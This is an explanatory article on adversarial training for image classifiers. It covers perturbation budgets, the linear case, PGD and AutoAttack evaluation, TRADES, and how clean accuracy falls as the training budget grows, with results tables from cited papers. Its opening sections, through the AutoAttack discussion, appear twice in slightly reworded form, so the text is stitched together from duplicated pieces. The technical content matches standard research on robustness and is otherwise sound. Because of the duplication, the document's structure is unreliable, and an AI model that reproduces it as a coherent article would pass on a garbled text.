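# Adversarial training with large perturbation budgets: its cost in clean accuracy, tuning and training data

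## What is adversarial training, and what does the perturbation budget control?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to answer correctly even when someone has tampered with its input. The developer alters each training example in the way that most increases the model's error, within a limit called the perturbation budget, ε, and trains the model on the altered version. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, so the alteration is usually a change to pixel values.

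Adversarial training responds to neural networks' weakness to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause an error. Networks that classify ordinary images well often fail on them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, a strong image network of the time, gave the photograph a different label. They also trained a network on a mixture of clean and altered handwritten digits. It misclassified 17.9% of altered digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network of the same kind.

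### The threat model and the usual budgets

A threat model specifies what the attacker may do. In the standard one, the attacker may replace an input x with any x + δ for which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, so the permitted inputs form a ball of radius ε around x. The attacker also knows everything about the model, including its weights.

The choice of norm matters as much as the value of ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ attacker may change every value by up to ε at once, and the "ball" of allowed changes is a box. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, so an ℓ2 attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. For example, a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 budget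 of 0.5 that researchers commonly use for such images.

Researchers pick ε so that every image in the ball should keep its true label, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*. The ball only roughly represents the changes that ought not to matter, since a slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but can lie far outside it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) say in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls have still become standard, largely because they are simple to state and compute with.

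Most of the evidence comes from four image datasets. The budgets below are for pixel values between 0 and 1, so 1/255 is one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 0.3, with 0.4 as a harder reference point |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs in 10 classes, 32 × 32 pixels | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
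| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size in 100 classes | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs in 1,000 classes | 4/255 (about 0.016) |

What counts as "large" therefore depends on the dataset. For CIFAR-10, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treats 8/255 as imperceptible and 16/255 as moderate, because at 16/255 some attacked images look unchanged and others look partly altered. Most other work on CIFAR-10 stops at 8/255, so 16/255 is large by the field's usual standard. At 32/255 the alterations are plainly visible and often change what the image shows.

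Perturbation budgets can be much larger on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still read a digit after every pixel has shifted substantially. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. No classifier can reliably label such a square, so 0.5 is a hard ceiling on the budget.

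### The linear case

For a linear classifier it is possible to work out exactly what the budget does. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights. The prediction is correct when y(w·x) is positive. After an attack the score becomes

y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + y(w·δ).

Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can choose each coordinate of δ separately, anywhere between −ε and +ε. The most damaging choice is δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ), which lowers the score by ε|wᵢ| in that coordinate. Over all coordinates the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, a sum that mathematicians call the ℓ1 norm, ‖w‖₁. The classifier is therefore robust at (x, y) exactly when

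y(w·x) > ε‖w‖₁.

For example, a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) gives the input x = (1, 0.5), whose label is y = +1, a score of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, the prediction stays correct for any ε below 1.5/3 = 0.5. With ε = 0.4, the worst attack moves x to (0.6, 0.9) and lowers the score to 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the prediction is still correct. With ε = 0.6, the attack reaches (0.4, 1.1) and the score becomes −0.3. Multiplying w by ten would not raise the limit on ε, because the clean score and ‖w‖₁ would both grow tenfold.

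The condition also explains why tiny changes can do so much harm. If the average absolute weight is m and the input has d coordinates, the attacker can lower the score by εmd, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images under the worst attack with ε = 0.25.

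Ordinary logistic regression minimises log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))), and the adversarial version minimises log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x))). The budget ε sets how heavily each unit of weight is penalised. With a larger ε, the penalty for putting weight on a faintly informative pixel outweighs the benefit, so training favours a model that uses fewer and stronger signals.

### Projected gradient descent and the training objective

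A deep network offers no such formula for the worst attack. Over short distances, however, its loss (the number that training tries to make small) behaves roughly like a linear function of the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which way to push each one. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

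x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

One big step can go wrong when the loss curves inside the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Writing η for the step size, a single PGD step is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η·sign(∇ₓL)),

where Π denotes projection, which means moving the point back to the nearest permitted one if it has left the ball. In an ℓ∞ ball this amounts to clipping each pixel separately.

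On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of ε = 8 and a step size of η = 2, in brightness levels out of 255, and took seven steps from a random starting point within the budget. If a pixel value is 100 in the original image, the attack can set it anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose it starts at 103. While the gradient for that pixel stays positive, the first step raises the value to 105 and the second to 107. A third would raise it to 109, which is outside the budget, so the projection sets it to 108. If the gradient later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value starts to fall.

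Adversarial training puts this attack inside the ordinary training loop. With θ for the model's parameters, the objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. In practice, training runs PGD on each example in a batch, then updates θ to lower the loss on the altered batch. It repeats this with new attacks because the old ones targeted the model as it was before the update. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* notes that setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training. The budget ε only sets the size of the region over which the model's loss has to be low.

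PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss, so it matters how close it gets. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The runs reached many different points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker relying on gradients is unlikely to do much better. This conclusion has held up fairly well for their own models, but rather badly for some later defences.

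### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a trained model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly however an attacker alters them within the test budget. The test budget is the ε used in evaluation, which can differ from the ε used in training.

Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the examples the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. For a single CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

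This makes it easy to overestimate a model's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many such overestimates to two faults in ordinary PGD. The first is a fixed step size, which often leaves the attack stuck below the highest loss it could reach. The second is the use of cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, so the attack can fail even if the model isn't robust.

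Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using cross-entropy
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction
- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients at all

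An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, one of which fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The model of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. I would not put much weight on robust accuracy measured with plain PGD alone, particularly for an unusual defence.

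## What is adversarial training, and what does the perturbation budget control?

Adversarial training is a way to train a machine-learning model to give correct answers even when someone has tampered with its input. The developer alters each training example in the way that most increases the model's error, within a limit called the perturbation budget (ε), and trains the model on the altered version. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, so the alterations are usually changes to pixel values.

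Neural networks that classify ordinary images well often fail on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to cause an error. Adversarial training is meant to reduce these failures. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, a strong image network of the time, gave it a different label. They also trained a network on a mixture of clean and altered pictures of handwritten digits. It got 17.9% of altered digits wrong, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network of the same kind.

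### The threat model and the usual budgets

A threat model specifies what the attacker may do. In the standard one, the attacker may replace an input x with any x + δ for which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is a norm that measures the size of the change. The permitted inputs form a ball of radius ε around x. The attacker also knows everything about the model, including its weights.

The choice of norm matters as much as the size of ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ attacker may change every value by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so an ℓ2 attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well above the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that researchers commonly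 use for such images.

The ball roughly approximates the set of changes that should not affect how an image is classified. Researchers choose ε so that every image in the ball should keep its true label, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*. The approximation is rough because a slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but can lie far outside the ball. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) say in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain, though the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls have become standard.

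Most of the evidence comes from four image datasets. The budgets below are for pixel values between 0 and 1, so 1/255 is one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 0.3, with 0.4 as a harder reference point |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs in 10 classes, 32 × 32 pixels | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
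| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size in 100 classes | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs in 1,000 classes | 4/255 (about 0.016) |

Which perturbation budgets count as "large" depends on the dataset. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues treat 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible and 16/255 as moderate, because at 16/255 some attacked images look unchanged and others look partly altered. Most other work on CIFAR-10 stops at 8/255, so 16/255 is large by the field's usual standard. At 32/255 the alterations are plainly visible and often change what the image shows.

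MNIST tolerates much larger budgets because nearly all its pixels are either black or white, and people can still read a digit after every pixel has changed substantially. But the budget has a hard limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can identify correctly.

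### The linear case

For a linear classifier it is possible to work out exactly what the budget does. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights. The prediction is correct when y(w·x) is positive. After an attack the score becomes

y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + y(w·δ).

Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can choose each coordinate of δ separately, anywhere between −ε and +ε. The most damaging choice is δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ), which lowers the score by ε|wᵢ| in that coordinate. Over all coordinates the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, a sum that mathematicians call the ℓ1 norm, ‖w‖₁. The classifier is therefore robust at (x, y) exactly when

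y(w·x) > ε‖w‖₁.

For a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1), the input x = (1, 0.5) with label y = +1 has a clean score of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, the prediction stays correct for any ε below 1.5/3 = 0.5. With ε = 0.4, the worst attack moves x to (0.6, 0.9) and lowers the score to 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. With ε = 0.6, it moves x to (0.4, 1.1) and the score falls to −0.3, so the prediction is wrong. Multiplying w by ten would not raise the threshold, because the clean score and ‖w‖₁ would both grow tenfold.

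The condition also explains why tiny changes can do so much harm. If the average absolute weight is m and the input has d coordinates, the attacker can lower the score by εmd, which grows with d even though no coordinate changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images under the worst attack with ε = 0.25.

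Ordinary logistic regression minimises log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))), and adversarial training minimises log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x))). The budget ε sets the penalty per unit of weight. When ε is large enough, putting weight on a faintly informative pixel increases the loss more than it reduces it, so the best model relies on fewer and stronger signals.

### Projected gradient descent and the training objective

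A deep network offers no such formula for the worst attack. Over short distances, however, its loss (the number that training tries to make small) behaves roughly like a linear function of the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which way to push each one. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

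x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

One big step can go wrong when the loss curves inside the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Writing η for the step size, a single PGD step is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η·sign(∇ₓL)),

where Π denotes projection, which means moving the point back to the nearest permitted one if it has left the ball. In an ℓ∞ ball this amounts to clipping each pixel separately.

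For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and η = 2, in brightness levels out of 255, with seven steps from a random starting point in the ball. If a pixel value is 100 in the original image, the attack may place it anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose it starts at 103 and the gradient is positive. The first step takes it to 105 and the second to 107. A third would take it to 109, which is outside the budget, so the projection sets it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have moved, the value starts to fall.

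Adversarial training puts this attack inside the ordinary training loop. With θ for the model's parameters, the objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker chooses the perturbation that maximizes the loss, and the developer chooses θ to minimize that maximum. In practice, each training step runs PGD on every example in a batch and updates θ to lower the loss on the altered batch. The next step needs new attacks because the old ones were computed for the previous θ. The budget ε only sets the size of the region over which the loss has to be low. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training, as Liu, Salzmann and colleagues note in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*.

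PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum loss. To test how close it gets, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better. This conclusion has held up fairly well for their own models but rather badly for some later defences.

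### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a trained model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly no matter how an attacker alters the images within the test budget. This budget is the ε used in evaluation, which can differ from the ε used in training.

Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the examples the network still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors. On one CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps.

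This makes it easy to overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed such overestimates to two features of ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size, which often keeps the attack from reaching the highest loss it could. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model is extremely confident, the computer rounds the gradient of this loss to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow and the model can look robust even if it isn't.

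Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using cross-entropy
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction
- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients at all

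An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and one fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. A model by Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Robust accuracy measured only with plain PGD deserves some suspicion, particularly when the defence is unusual.

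RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack at the budgets in the table above, with a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ2 attacks at 0.5. It excludes models that behave randomly, have zero gradients or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these designs often block the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. AutoAttack was still the leaderboard's standard tool in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model counted from the leaderboard had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The averages over all 98 models in that ranking were 87.49% and 53.44%.

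### TRADES and its weight

The min-max objective trains on altered images only. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant that treats accuracy and stability separately. They split a model's robust error into the share of inputs that it gets wrong even without an attack, and the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

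L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities. The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The right-hand term measures how much the output changes when the attacker alters the image, without using the true label. The weight β, written as 1/λ in the original paper, sets how much that change counts. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. If β is very large, training favors a model that gives the same output for every image, which an attacker can't change but which is useless for classification.

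β has a large effect between those extremes. Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with ε fixed at 0.031 and varied only the weight, β. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 50.64%. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, the same change in β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier. Two developers can therefore both report training at 8/255 and end up with very different models, because the budget limits how far the attacker may go, while β sets how heavily training weights stability within that limit.

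### What a larger training budget buys, and its costs

Adversarial training tends to make a model robust to perturbations up to about the size of its training budget. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks with a range of test budgets, accuracy at every ε below the training value was at least as high as at the training value. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training value of 0.3. The main reason to train with a larger ε is to make the model robust to larger perturbations.

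Training with a larger perturbation budget can improve robustness to large perturbations but reduce it for smaller ones. Addepalli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with the standard PGD method at 8/255 and tested it with a strong gradient-based attack. Its robust accuracy was 49.03% at a test budget of 8/255 and 15.77% at 16/255. Training at 16/255 instead raised robust accuracy at the 16/255 test budget to 26.73% but lowered it at 8/255 to 46.66%.

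That gain comes with three drawbacks. First, clean accuracy usually falls as the training budget rises. Second, training becomes harder. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. A large budget can also make training fail outright, so developers have to search for a value that works. Third, a robust model may need more training examples than an ordinary one to reach the same error.

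## How much clean accuracy is lost, and how does the loss grow with the budget?

At the usual budgets, adversarially trained models are on average about 8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than comparable ordinary models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and about 14 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Doubling the perturbation budget used in training on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers accuracy by roughly another 16 to 18 points with some standard methods. The best recent models lose much less at 8/255, but there is little comparable evidence for larger budgets.

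### Robust and ordinary models at the usual budgets

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, which makes it hard to tell how much accuracy a developer gives up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary model of the same architecture (the network's type and size), because otherwise the robust model may be less accurate just because its network is weaker. The table shows how many points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is on average.

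| Dataset and budget | All robust models, against a matched architecture | Exact matches only | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust, against the median ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 4.6 |

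If an ordinary network has 95% accuracy, a robust one that trails it by 7.6 points makes about two and a half times as many mistakes, getting 12.6 images in 100 wrong instead of 5.

The matched figures are rough because Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models and used a related architecture for another 94. Counting only the exact matches makes little difference on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it reduces the gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points.

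The larger CIFAR-100 figure also seems to contain a mistake. Bunzel puts the top CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points behind its stand-in, which implies that the stand-in scored 95.34%. But that is the stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a standard network in this field, scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0 figure is therefore more reliable, though it is based on just ten models.

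Some of the other choices probably make the gap look too small. For ImageNet, Bunzel took many of the ordinary accuracies from the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models used extra real data, and many others trained on millions of synthetic images. The averages also include some failed defences. On RobustBench, four of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models have less than 2% robust accuracy.

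The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy at 8/255, about 6 points more than the average for all 98. Larger networks and more training data can improve both clean and robust accuracy, and the top models tend to have more of each, so their higher average doesn't show that robustness can be gained without losing clean accuracy. Comparing models within a ranking also can't isolate the effect of the budget, because they are all tested at the same one. The ℓ2 ranking has a smaller gap, which Bunzel attributes to a weaker attacker, but it also contains different models. Measuring how much clean accuracy is lost at a larger budget requires training with the same method at several budgets.

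### The same method at larger budgets

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) did this on CIFAR-10 with several fast training methods. One method was N-FGSM, which adds random noise to each image and then takes a single gradient-sign step, so it needs much less computation than PGD training. They measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD, evidently at each model's own training budget. The last column of the table gives AutoAttack results from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) for separately trained N-FGSM models.

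| Training and test budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.40% | 66.44% | – |
| 8/255 | 79.05% | 48.73% | 44.43% |
| 12/255 | 69.36% | 37.54% | 30.32% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% | 29.23% | 19.06% |

Clean accuracy falls almost linearly, by 8 to 10 points for every additional 4/255 of budget, with no sign of a sudden drop. The loss over the first 4/255 may be slightly smaller, at around 6 points, if measured from the 93.02% that VanillaBench gives for an ordinary ResNet-18, a small network. By 16/255 the model misclassifies nearly four in ten unaltered images.

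The difference between the two robustness tests grows from about 4 points at 8/255 to about 10 at 16/255. Some of this increase may come from differences between the training runs, but it suggests that plain PGD overstates robustness more at large budgets, where many papers rely on it. At 32/255, N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.78%, which is lower than the 10% a model would score by giving every image the same label, since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

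The decline also occurs with multi-step training. On CIFAR-100, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 22.68% at 8/255 to 10.30% at 16/255 with one-step N-FGSM training, and from 23.78% to 10.93% with ten-step PGD training.

Methods differ in how much clean accuracy they trade for robustness at the same budget. Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, adapts the size of its single step during training. At 16/255 it reached 67.66% clean accuracy and 27.12% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher than N-FGSM's, and its robust accuracy was 2.1 points lower. Another fast method, MultiGrad, had 74.87% clean accuracy at 16/255, slightly more than at 12/255, but its robust accuracy was zero because training had collapsed. Surprisingly high clean accuracy at a large budget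 can therefore be a sign of collapsed training.

Even with ε fixed at 8/255, the strength of the training attack matters. SORA draws the step for each pixel value at random, up to a cap. Teymourian and colleagues tried three caps:

| Largest step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5ε | 83.97% | 45.70% |
| 2ε | 79.84% | 48.70% |
| 2.5ε | 75.87% | 49.36% |

Each increase cost about 4 points of clean accuracy. The first added 3 points of robust accuracy, and the second added less than 1.

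For multi-step training on CIFAR-10, the most useful comparison is still that of Addepalli and colleagues (2022), whose robust accuracies for PGD training appeared earlier. They ran the same test on TRADES, FAT and AWP. FAT stops the training attack early, once the model has misclassified the attacked image a set number of times, and AWP perturbs the model's weights as well as the images.

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
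|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 15.77% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.41% | 15.18% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.68% | 22.93% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.85% | 15.92% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 10.10% |

With PGD, the larger training budget lowered clean accuracy by 16.2 points and raised robustness at 16/255 by 11.0 points. With FAT, clean accuracy fell by 9.1 points and robustness rose by 7.8. TRADES and AWP got worse on all three measures, including robustness at the budget they trained for.

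The loss of clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much robustness a model gains. At 16/255, the FAT and TRADES models had almost identical clean accuracy, but FAT's robust accuracy at that budget was more than twice as high.

### Why a larger training budget can reduce robustness to smaller attacks

It may seem odd that training at 16/255 can make a model less robust at 8/255, since the larger ball contains the smaller one. For any single image the intuition is right: if no attack within 16/255 works, no attack within 8/255 works either. But a model can only be robust on images that it classifies correctly in the first place. Robust accuracy is therefore a product of two numbers:

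robust accuracy = clean accuracy × share of correct answers that survive the attack.

The results for PGD training in the table above give these values:

| Training budget | Test budget | Clean accuracy | Share surviving | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 81.1% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| 16/255 | 8/255 | 64.9% | 71.9% | 46.7% |
| 8/255 | 16/255 | 81.1% | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| 16/255 | 16/255 | 64.9% | 41.2% | 26.7% |

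Training with the larger budget made correct answers more likely to survive both attacks. At a test budget of 8/255, the improvement was too small to offset the lower clean accuracy, but at 16/255 the share of correct answers that survived more than doubled, which was enough to offset it.

A linear classifier shows one way this can happen. Suppose a pixel is on average 12 brightness levels above a midpoint for one class and 12 below it for the other. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can reduce the average distance from the midpoint to 4, but the pixel still indicates the right class. With 16 levels, the attacker can push the pixel 4 levels past the midpoint, so it indicates the wrong class. If ε is the budget, each unit of weight on the pixel adds 12 − ε to the worst-case score on average, which is +4 at a budget of 8 and −4 at 16.

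Training at 16 levels therefore tends to remove the weight from this pixel, so the model loses a signal that would have helped it on clean images and under attacks of 8 levels. A deep network has far more complicated features, but the same logic applies to any feature strong enough to survive the smaller attack but too weak to survive the larger one.

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the large drop in clean accuracy to another cause. At 16/255, some attacked images start to resemble a different class, but the model is still trained to predict the original label. Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, relaxes this requirement.

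Lower clean accuracy does not explain the TRADES results, because the larger training budget also made correct predictions easier to change. When the budget rose to 16/255, the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under an 8/255 attack fell from 61.6% to 47.3%, and the share that stayed correct under a 16/255 attack fell from 23.9% to 13.4%. One possible reason is that a model can reduce the TRADES penalty by making low-confidence predictions on every input. Its correct predictions may then have such small margins that an attack easily changes them. A larger ε makes the penalty bigger, so a weight β that works at 8/255 could be too high at 16/255.

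### How far the best models have closed the gap

At the standard budgets, newer models have improved in both clean and robust accuracy. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The leader in April 2026 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a much larger network, and its training used 300 million synthetic images.

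The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first on VanillaBench ranks second on RobustBench. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to a network after adversarial training. An attack adapted to MeanSparse cut the model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%.

Some stronger results are not on the leaderboard, which had no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with TRADES and synthetic images. Their largest model, ViT-L/2, had higher clean and robust accuracy than the leaderboard's top models on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

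*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists ImageNet results for four leading robust models. The best is Swin-L, a transformer. The results come from a random sample of 1,000 images, so their margin of error is about 3 points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model's clean accuracy |
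|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (leaderboard) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (leaderboard) | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 91.0% |

The remaining gap depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. On CIFAR-10, ViT-L/2 is about as accurate as an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which scores 94.78% on RobustBench and 96.0% in VanillaBench. On CIFAR-100, it is slightly more accurate than the same network. But this comparison favors ViT-L/2, which had 50 million synthetic images and a very long training run. It is still 3.7 points behind the best ordinary models on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 points behind on CIFAR-100. Swin-L is about 11 points behind on ImageNet.

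Combining two networks can recover more clean accuracy. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-100 system called MixedNUTS that mixes the outputs of a robust network with those of a more accurate one. Its clean accuracy is 83.08%, nearly 8 points above the leader's, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, less than 1 point below the leader's. The system has to run both networks on every image.

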